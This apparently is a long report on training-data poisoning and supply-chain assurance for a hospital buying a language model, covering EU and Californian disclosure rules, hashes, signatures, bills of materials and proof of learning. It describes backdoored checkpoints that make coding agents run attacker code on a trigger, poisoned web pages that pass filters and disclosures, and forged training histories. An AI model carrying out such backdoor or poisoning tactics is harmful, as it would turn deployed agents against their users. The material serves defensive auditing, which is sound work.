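The company that adapts a model for the hospital may start from a version someone else fine-tuned and put online. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, examines the checkpoint route. It assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. The study tested this attack with two models and three of the programs that connect a model to a computer's files and commands. When the agent read something containing the trigger, it carried out the attacker's action up to 96.2% of the time. The backdoored models kept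 their ordinary coding ability, and some did better than the clean version on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them.

The number of documents hardly matters here, because the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning and can use as much poison as needed. An audit of the original web corpus would find nothing. The attacker can also tie the backdoor to one connecting program, so a buyer who tests the model in a different one may never see it. Syros and colleagues say there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor. However, the trigger appeared in their models' written reasoning when the backdoor fired, so a company that keeps those records might be able to work out afterwards what had happened.

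### Why "99.99% checked" is little comfort

Suppose the hospital's vendor states that it checked 99.99% of its pretraining text. If the corpus has 260 billion tokens, 26 million are unchecked, enough to hold the 250 gibberish documents 62 times over. If it has 11 trillion tokens, the unchecked part could hold them about 2,600 times over. The same percentage leaves far more unchecked text in the larger corpus, where an attacker needs no more documents than in the smaller one.

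A lot depends on how the vendor chose which documents to leave unchecked. If it skipped documents at random, it would have checked almost all of 250 poisoned documents scattered through the corpus. If it skipped a late delivery of forum pages because the deadline was close, all 250 could be in that delivery. The hospital should ask what the unchecked text was and where it came from.

"Checked" also needs a definition, since software can read a document and fail to recognise it as poison. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents, but the detection rate needed depends on how many the attacker plants. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few, so a filter that caught 60% of a 250-document attack would have stopped it. If the attacker planted 25,000, the same filter would miss 10,000, and it would have to catch 99.6% to leave only 100. A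 detection rate is therefore useful only alongside an estimate of how many documents an attacker could have placed.

A vendor could measure some of this on its own model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and test which ones remain after training. If 100 copies of the marmalade rhyme had no effect and 1,000 did, the vendor would know roughly how much poison of that kind its full training process tolerates, without extrapolating from a 13-billion-parameter experiment. If it also ran the planted pages through its filters first, it could tell the hospital how many got through. This would test the product the hospital is buying, but a good result would not rule out an attack, because a real attacker's text might be harder to spot or easier to learn.

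## What published training-data disclosures reveal and leave out

Vendors can choose whether to plant test backdoors in their own models, but the European Union and California now require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. A hospital can read these summaries without signing an agreement. They mainly cover the source claim, which is the vendor's statement of which data it collected. Lawmakers designed them largely to address copyright and privacy.

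### Datasheets, model cards and nutrition labels

Both laws build on voluntary practices that researchers proposed. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components, explaining who made the dataset, what it contains, and how it was collected and cleaned. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards.

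Two questions in the datasheet proposal are useful for auditing a dataset for poisoning. One is whether the dataset depends on outside resources, such as web pages, that might change. An honest answer would reveal the weakness that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated by buying expired domains. The other is whether the dataset's makers kept the raw data after cleaning it, which an investigator needs to trace a suspicious sentence back to its page. Neither law requires vendors to answer these questions.

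Developers only partly adopted model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in which only 44.2% of models had a card. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the newer legal requirements partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for AI. A nutrition label lists a food's intended ingredients and would not reveal contamination, just as a list of training-data sources would not reveal that someone had poisoned the data.

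### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to publish a summary of a model's training content by the time they put the model on the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and providers of openly released models must publish one too.

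| Part of the template | What the vendor reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, release date and any model it modified | The training data of the model it modified |
| Size and content | One of three size ranges, the kinds of content, the languages and the month of the latest data | The exact size and the proportions of the sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one | The names of smaller ones |
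| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | Who supplied them and what they contain |
| Other private data | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Pages it crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, months of collection, kinds of website and the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains and every page address |
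| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data themselves |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced them | The generated text |
| Other sources, such as examples written by hired workers | A description | Who wrote them |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Any other filtering |

The disclosed size ranges are loose, with the middle range for text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. But the hospital would learn little about its poisoning risk from the exact size, because the poison's share of the corpus made no difference in the gibberish experiments. The missing proportions of each source matter more, because a developer can train on favoured sources several times over, and a poisoned page in one of them would then count several times too.

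The list of domains is the most detailed part of the summary. Vendors list the top 10% of domains by how much text they took from each, so a vendor that crawled 800,000 domains lists 80,000. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so for the same crawl they can list just 1,000. The list favours big sites and will often omit an obscure blog. Vendors give only top-level names such as "example.com", so a single entry for a blogging service may cover thousands of writers.

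A vendor may not need to list any domains, because the list covers only pages that the vendor crawled or had crawled on its behalf. The Commission counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a vendor that took all its web text from there only has to name it and give a link. Vendors have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of their public data of the same kind. A vendor with 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a collection of 300 billion tokens unnamed, which is more than the whole corpus of the largest model in the gibberish experiments.

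The Commission recommends, but does not require, that vendors tell people with a legitimate interest whether they used content from a domain missing from the list. It had copyright owners in mind, but a hospital that has read about a poisoned site could try asking whether a vendor used it.

The Commission asks for less detail about licensed data, reasoning that the copyright owners are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital, which is not a party and may want to know whether the supplier checked the data for poisoning.

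None of the mandatory fields concerns poisoning. The closest is the field on illegal content, where vendors describe the blocklists, keywords or software classifiers they used to remove material such as terrorist content. But a poisoned page can be legal, so these filters may miss it. A vendor that searched for poison could describe the search in an optional box for other information about processing.

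The hospital may also be buying from a company that adapted someone else's model. If that company changed the model enough to count as its provider under EU rules, it must publish a summary that names the original model, but the summary only has to cover the data the company added. If it made smaller changes, it doesn't have to publish a summary. The original model may not have a summary yet either, because developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one. Blankvoort and colleagues found this gap in Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Its developers had modified an earlier model but gave no details of it, and the researchers could only assume that the earlier model predated the rules. A summary also doesn't have to cover documents that a model looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them.

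### Who checks the summaries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a vendor has filled in the template correctly. It does not check individual works or whether a vendor used particular content, so it would probably not alert a vendor that had left a forum off its list by mistake.

Vendors have reason to be careful, because breaking the EU's rules can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and also allow it to evaluate models and restrict access to them.

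The enforcement reported so far consists of inquiries. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the Commission's first use of its new powers that month as a demand for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office is also investigating whether the training-data summaries comply, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

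Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build on other firms' models. This could help smaller vendors. For example, a medical software company might be able to use the channel to complain about a supplier that won't explain its training data.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on twelve topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through them:

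1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. what the data do for the system
3. how many data points there are, as a range if necessary
4. what kinds of data they are
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
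9. whether the developer cleaned or processed them, and why
10. when it collected them, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

California's ninth disclosure topic requires a developer to say why it cleaned its data. The European template does not require this. A developer that searched for poisoned documents could report the search there, but it could also write only "to improve quality". That phrase would describe the removal of duplicates equally well, so a buyer could not tell which the developer had done. Unlike the European template, California does not require a list of domains.

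California's rules for companies that adapt models are stricter in one respect, because retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works counts as a substantial update and requires a new disclosure. But the law covers systems for use by the public, and its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff. A drafting assistant built only for doctors may therefore need no disclosure, even if its underlying general model does.

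The law contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's AI training data law entirely, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. It says that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect.

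California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts usually protect such commercial speech less than other speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state with a similar argument.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, and the duty to publish remains in force.

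California's lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. If the law survives because its summaries are too general to reveal secrets, buyers probably won't be able to use them to identify a poisoned source either.

### What vendors have published

OpenAI's California disclosure lists a few broad groups of data, including public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. Popular AI notes that the disclosure groups data across OpenAI's systems, so a hospital that licenses one model can't tell how much of the description applies to that model. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*,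 calls early compliance with the two laws vague and compares it to theatre.

Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by a writer otherwise fairly sympathetic to the industry, argues that the disclosure plainly fails to meet the spirit of the law. The article also faults the law for demanding precision about unimportant matters such as dates. But for a buyer worried about poisoning, dates are among the most useful details in a summary, because attacks happen at particular times.

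Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes its data sources just as broadly, so a poisoned dataset from almost any supplier would fit the description. The list, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, includes user data, AI-generated data, and other datasets that Google acquires or generates "in the course of its business operations".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish system cards and risk reports, longer documents about a model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the harm it might do. A hospital that finds poisoning mentioned in one should look at what the developer checked. The developer may have filtered the corpus for harmful content, searched it for text that could plant a backdoor, or tested the finished model, and these are different checks. "Poisoning" can also mean an AI system tampering with the data for its successor. Reassurance about that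 risk would not tell the hospital whether an outsider's poisoned web pages got into the corpus.

### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade the European summaries. They split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the vendor gave a contact address, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They gave important checks more weight and combined the results into separate grades for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

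In January 2026, researchers found only four training-data summaries, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. The best summary, for the Apertus models from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. To the question of whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

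By early December 2026, however, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had found 80 summaries, including at least one from each of those six companies, and had graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, that, based on a preliminary analysis, should have had a summary but apparently did not.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
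|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The open projects did best, while the large commercial developers that a hospital is more likely to buy from mostly got Cs and Ds. These grades measure how well a vendor filled in the template. The graders read the summaries without access to the training data, so they could spot evasive answers but couldn't check whether the answers were true. A vendor can also get a good grade while disclosing little. Bria AI's image model earned 95% for usefulness in January partly because the company said it had used only licensed data, which the template requires very little detail about.

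Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers' disclosures in general, not just the summaries. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in its December 2025 edition. Orr notes that training data, especially how companies acquired them, were among the most opaque subjects.

### One summary for two corpora

Better compliance would not reveal a small amount of poison in the corpus, because even a perfect summary looks the same with or without it. Suppose a vendor crawls forty million pages from 800,000 domains between January and March 2026, with an average of 1,000 tokens per page. In a second version, someone has posted one marmalade page on each of 250 forums that the vendor crawls anyway. These pages have 1,680 tokens each, like the documents in the gibberish experiments, and all pass the vendor's filters. The vendor fills in both governments' summaries honestly.

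| Subject | Without the poison | With the poison | What the vendor publishes in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40,000,000,000 | 40,000,420,000 | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (EU) |
| Pages | 40,000,000 | 40,000,250 | About 40 million (California) |
| Domains | 800,000 | 800,000 | The same 80,000 names (EU) |
| Kinds of site | News, blogs, forums | News, blogs, forums | News, blogs, forums (EU) |
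| Collection period | January to March 2026 | January to March 2026 | January to March 2026 (both) |
| Cleaning | Removed duplicates and spam | Removed duplicates and spam, but not the marmalade pages | Removed duplicates and spam, to improve quality (California) |
| Illegal content | Used a blocklist | Used a blocklist, which contained none of the forums | Used a blocklist (EU) |

The remaining answers, about copyright, personal information, licensing and synthetic data, don't change either. The list of domains would change only if one extra page pushed a forum into the top 10%, and even then the forum wouldn't look odd to a reader.

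The summary could change if the attacker put all 250 pages on one newly bought domain. That domain would hold 420,000 tokens, compared with an average of 50,000 per domain, so it might well appear on the list. A reader would then have to notice one unfamiliar name among 80,000 and have a reason to suspect it. The attacker could avoid even that small risk of detection by spreading the pages across several domains.

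With a hundred times as many marmalade pages, 25,000 in all, the corpus would contain 40.04 billion tokens and about 40 million pages, so the vendor would still publish the same figures. A machine-readable inventory with a fingerprint of every file would differ between the clean and poisoned corpora, but the fingerprints alone would not show which one was poisoned.

### What a buyer can still learn

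Disclosure can help by connecting a vendor to problems that others have already found. Suppose the hospital reads about Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026. If the vendor's European summary accurately gives June 2025 as the month of its latest data, text from Poison Fountain can't be in the model's training data. If the latest month is March 2026, the hospital has a reason to ask the vendor about it. The later date doesn't prove exposure, since an archive collected in 2026 may contain only older pages. OpenAI's starting date of around 2018 is less useful, because most attacks that might be reported will have happened since then.

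Dates are more useful when the vendor also names its sources. An auditor searching for reverted Wikipedia edits needs the snapshot's date. If the vendor gave only a collection period of several years, the auditor would have dozens of snapshots to consider.

When a vendor names a public dataset such as FineWeb, outsiders can do some of the checking by searching it themselves. A hospital without the staff to do this can look for published searches, like the one that found a tarpit's page in FineWeb. It then needs to know which edition the vendor used and which parts it kept. The European template requires vendors to disclose only their "general approach" to selecting parts of a dataset, and a vendor may have filtered out a bad page that a search finds. Finding one bad page is therefore weaker evidence about the vendor's training data than finding none in the whole collection.

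If a vendor names the filters it used, a hospital can also look up how they did in tests like those on Poison Fountain's text, though the results apply only to that kind of text. If the vendor says only that it filtered for quality, the hospital can't tell whether the filters would have let through half the false text or almost none.

A summary can also reveal a supplier that the hospital didn't know about. The European template requires a vendor to name any general-purpose model it modified, and any such model on the market that it used to generate synthetic data. If researchers later find a backdoor in one of those models, the hospital will know to ask whether its product is affected. This is probably the easiest part of the summary to use, because it requires no storage or technical skill.

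Public disclosure also has some value because it commits the vendor to its account. While filling in the form, a careless vendor may discover that nobody recorded which snapshot it downloaded. If a vendor lies, a former employee or a rival could contradict it, and it could be fined in Europe. Orr warns that documentation often turns a messy process into a tidy story afterwards, so a confident summary doesn't show that the vendor kept good records at the time. The hospital can ask the vendor when its staff wrote the underlying records and whether it still has them.

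Orr also argues that knowing what a dataset contains is not enough without knowing how and why developers chose it. Outsiders do not know how the large laboratories' crawlers discover new pages or decide which to collect. This matters for poisoning because a stranger can more easily reach a crawler that follows every new link than one that prioritises long-established sites. Publishing those rules would help auditors, but it would also help attackers, who could target the sites the crawler prioritises or time their changes to its visits. Publishing the filters' names seems less risky, because Graf and colleagues found that feedback from filters did not significantly improve the poison's chances of passing.

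Some of this information is safer to share privately, and a hospital can ask for it in a contract. The public summary helps the hospital decide what to ask. If a vendor names Common Crawl but not the releases it used, the hospital can ask for their dates. If the vendor says it cleaned the data "to improve quality", the hospital can ask whether anyone checked for poisoned data and what they would have counted as evidence of it.

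## Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A vendor's published summary can name the crawl it used, but it can't establish the integrity claim, which is that the files haven't changed since the vendor collected them. Vendors can support that claim with hashes, which reveal changes to a file, and digital signatures, which show who vouched for it. A bill of materials, a structured list of a product's components, can include both.

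### What a hash can detect

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9, and that of "Hello World" begins with a591a6d4. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash and will get the same result. But nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an intruder who rewrites a saved page can't choose wording that leaves the hash unchanged.

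Suppose the vendor hashes each of its forty million pages in March. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up 1.28 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the vendor hashes the pages again in December, every page that has changed will have a different hash. This works only if the intruder couldn't change the list as well, so the vendor has to keep a copy somewhere else or publish it.

### One short value for the whole corpus

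A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces the list to a single value. The vendor hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any document changes the root, so a vendor that publishes the root commits to the entire corpus without revealing any of it.

For example, a corpus might contain four documents, A to D, with the hashes 12, 45, 83 and 31. Real hashes are too long to combine by hand, so these have only two digits. In this example, combining two hashes gives the last two digits of the sum of 3 times the left hash and 7 times the right hash.

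A and B: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51

C and D: 3 × 83 + 7 × 31 = 466, which gives 66

Root: 3 × 51 + 7 × 66 = 615, which gives 15

The vendor publishes the root, 15. Later, an auditor who has a copy of document C asks whether it was in the corpus. The vendor sends two numbers, 31 (the hash of D) and 51 (the combined hash of A and B). The auditor hashes C to get 83, combines it with 31 to get 66, and combines 51 with that to get 15. This matches the published root, so C was in the corpus, and the auditor never had to see A, B or D. If the auditor's copy differed from the vendor's and had the hash 90, the same steps would give 87 and then 62, which doesn't match the root.

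With such simple arithmetic, a cheat could easily find other numbers that lead to 15. Real hash trees prevent this by using a function such as SHA-256. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a hash tree that logs website security certificates. It uses different prefixes for hashing documents and for hashing pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a document.

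The number of hashes in a proof grows slowly with the number of documents, because each level of the tree halves the number of values. For *n* documents it is at most log₂ *n*, rounded up. A proof for one page among forty million needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, and a proof for one among four billion needs at most 32, or 1,024 bytes.

A similar proof can show that a vendor only added to its corpus. If the vendor adds ten million pages in April, it can prove with at most 27 hashes that the new tree still contains all the March pages, unchanged and in the same order.

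The hospital would usually rather know that a page is absent, but this kind of tree can't show that with a short proof. The auditor would have to search the full list of hashes. A vendor may be reluctant to publish that list, because anyone with a copy of a page, including its copyright owner, could then check whether the vendor had used it. The search also finds only exact copies, so a marmalade page with one extra space would not match.

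In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each document's hash covers its text and a record of its source, licence and how the developer processed it. A vendor using this design couldn't later relabel a forum post as a newspaper article without changing the root, but it could have recorded the wrong source in the first place.

A vendor could also give the hospital one root and a regulator another. Laurie and colleagues warn of a similar problem with certificate logs, where different users can see different versions of the same log. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for training datasets, so that everyone can check that a maintainer gave them the same data. Until such logs exist, a vendor's customers could at least compare the roots they received.

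### What a signature adds

Anyone can hash a file, so a matching hash can't show who published it, but a digital signature can. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. If someone replaces only the weights, verification fails.

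The buyer also has to know whose key it is. OMS allows publishers to use keys that nobody else has vouched for, so an attacker can produce a valid signature. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, addresses this by tying each signature to an account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher's training software obtains a certificate that names the account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. A company can watch the log for models that a dishonest employee has signed in its name, and a buyer can check that the signature belongs to the account they expected.

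NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A buyer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks them with a free program. One of the signed models is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature can confirm that NVIDIA published this copy, but not what text Meta used to train the model.

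OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind OMS, has also worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) suggests this would help, since it found that requiring signatures led to more of them and that dedicated tools improved their quality.

Even a genuine signature from a reputable company doesn't show that a file is safe. HiddenLayer, a security company whose staff helped write OMS, cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which backdoored software went undetected for months, partly because it carried a valid signature. Similarly, if a vendor unknowingly trains on the marmalade pages and then signs the model, the poisoning could go undetected.

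A hospital with only API access can't check a signature, because it never receives the files. If it buys from a company that downloaded an open model, it can ask whether the company checked the signature and which account the company expected to have signed the model.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components of their programs, so customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to require a bill of materials for AI, or equivalent documentation.

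In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of what such a document should contain. Several items bear on poisoning:

- for each dataset, its hash, its origin, how the developer collected and processed it, and any dataset it came from
- for each model, the hash of its files, how the developer trained it and which earlier models it came from
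- for the document itself, its author, the date of its last update and a digital signature

The G7 list includes a dataset hash, which the European and Californian summaries don't require, but the list is voluntary. It describes the hash only as "over the dataset file", which could mean the raw pages or the filtered text. If the vendor hashed only the filtered text, an intruder could have altered the raw pages beforehand without causing a mismatch. A single hash for the whole file also can't show an auditor which page was altered, though a vendor could supply the root of a hash tree instead.

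The formats require much less. SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires a record to give the licence that the dataset's makers declared and the licence that the record's author concluded applies. Describing how the makers collected and cleaned the data is optional. A record can therefore meet the standard and give the hospital almost no information about its exposure to poisoning.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of a bill of materials someone could fill in from public information. The researchers ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator also scored each bill for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and none scored above 69.

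| Field | Share of documents with the field filled in |
|---|---|
| Format, serial number and other required fields | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The required fields identify the document and its format, which is why every document had them. The generator also filled the description field with placeholder text, so a buyer who only checked for empty fields would have overrated nearly every document. The training information field was empty for all 97,940 models, which may only mean that the generator couldn't fill it in. A vendor writing its own document could do much better, since it doesn't have to rely on public pages.

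A signed bill of materials can still be wrong. The signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the author may have left out a dataset. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it. He proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to the model's answers, but his draft is not an adopted standard.

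### Which kinds of poisoning the records expose

These records are most useful when someone changes a file after an honest party has hashed it. The table covers the case of an honest vendor that checks every hash and signature.

| What the attacker did | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Bought an expired domain after a dataset's maintainers had hashed its pages | The download doesn't match the hash |
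| Bought the domain before anyone had hashed its pages | The hash matches the poisoned page |
| Edited Wikipedia just before a snapshot | The snapshot's hash matches, with the edit included |
| Posted a comment before the crawler arrived | The hash matches the page, with the comment included |
| Broke into the vendor's storage and rewrote saved pages | The pages don't match the earlier hashes |
| Replaced a model's weights on a download site | The signature check fails |
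| Published a backdoored model under the attacker's own name | The signature is valid and names the attacker's account |

For text, the poisoning routes that hashes can't detect are probably the more important ones. If developers start from Common Crawl, checking a hash protects them against changes made after the crawl. But poisoned comments and pages from services like Poison Fountain are already poisoned when the crawler saves them, so they pass the hash check.

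### When harmless changes break the hash

Hashing a corpus takes little computation. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up 44 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in about 12 hours.

Losing usable data is a bigger problem for collections distributed only as lists of URLs. A developer who insisted on exact hash matches would have lost two-thirds of the older image collection that Carlini and colleagues checked, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing.

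A perceptual hash, which stays about the same when an image changes only slightly, would save many of the lost images. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. Ignoring small edits to a page's text would carry a similar risk, because an attacker may need only a small edit to add a trigger.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by storing pages when they first collect them, as Common Crawl does. They can then hash the stored copies, which don't change when the website does. Many dataset maintainers publish addresses instead, mainly because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

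Hashes are also no use if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face photographs already came with hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them. Among the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one could check the hashes, and one of those two scripts required the user to run the check as a separate step. A hospital should therefore ask the vendor how many files failed the check and what happened to them. A vendor that can't say how many failed may not have run the check.

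### Finding affected models after a discovery

Suppose researchers discover the marmalade pages a year after the hospital buys its model, and publish copies of all 250. A vendor that kept a hash of every page can look for them in minutes. If it finds them, its bills of materials show which models it trained on that corpus and which other models it built from those. The hospital can then check whether its model is listed. Without these records, the vendor would have to search whatever old files it still had and ask its staff which ones they had used.

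The vendor needs each page's address and capture date as well as its hash, because the researchers' copy of a page may differ slightly from the vendor's. The vendor also needs hashes from before and after filtering, since removing a menu or an advertisement changes the hash.

Records of a model's ancestry matter just as much, because even a little fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. The hospital can't recognise a descendant of a poisoned model by comparing hashes, so it has to rely on someone having recorded where the model came from.

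Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used public information to try to trace where 16,977 Hugging Face models had been used. A security database had flagged these models for problems such as files that can run malicious code when opened. The researchers searched public code for the models' names and followed the tags that developers use to record which model they started from. They found the names of 3,757 flagged models in more than 5,000 code repositories, along with 419 fine-tuned descendants and more than 1,200 online applications.

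One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had about 655,000 downloads. The researchers traced it to 449 repositories, 24 fine-tuned models and 82 applications by searching for its public name in code and for tags that listed it as the starting point. The search would miss renamed copies, untagged models and private systems such as a hospital's. It can also overcount, since a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone still runs it.

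Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 program files used the flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Signatures therefore probably did not protect these projects, even where publishers had signed the models.

The G7 group says that a bill of materials is not enough on its own and that organisations need to connect it to security warnings and scanning tools. The hospital therefore needs to keep a dated copy for each version of the model it uses and have someone check new warnings against it. The vendor of a hosted model may update it without sending any files, so the hospital also needs to record which version was running and when. If a warning about the marmalade pages then names a corpus on the list, the hospital can stop using the model for discharge letters while the vendor investigates. If the corpus is not on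 the list, the hospital can be less sure of the result, because the corpus may still have gone into the model.

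## Proving that a model was trained on the declared data

A bill of materials helps the hospital only if the vendor trained the model on the listed data and nothing else, and hash commitments can't prove that it did.

Training the model again on the declared data and comparing the results would take as much computation as the original training. The result would also be unclear, because even if the declaration were true, noise in the hardware's calculations would give the retrained model slightly different weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. Most of these methods need the vendor's help from before training starts.

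### How researchers broke proof of learning

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof of learning* to settle who had trained a model. The person claiming the model hands over the checkpoints saved during training and the data used between them. A verifier picks a few neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from one to the next, and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. The scheme assumes that forging such a history would take at least as much computation as training the model.

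Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history with less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) summarises them. A forger who already has the finished model can pick starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished ones, and so needs only a short history. The forger can also invent or reorder training data so that each step moves the weights toward the finished ones. An auditor who repeats a few steps may not detect either trick, because the forger actually ran those training steps.

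The result from Kong and colleagues is more worrying for a hospital. They forged training histories for small networks that supported false claims about the training data. A vendor could similarly train on any data, then forge a record in which a clean corpus leads to the same model. Proof of learning offers little protection against this because it was only meant to stop forgers who use less computation than the original training.

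### What the vendor commits to

Choi and colleagues set out to stop forgers with larger budgets as well. They define a *Proof-of-Training-Data* as any protocol that lets a vendor convince a verifier which data produced a model. In their version, the vendor gives a trusted auditor a transcript containing the training data, code, settings, and checkpoints.

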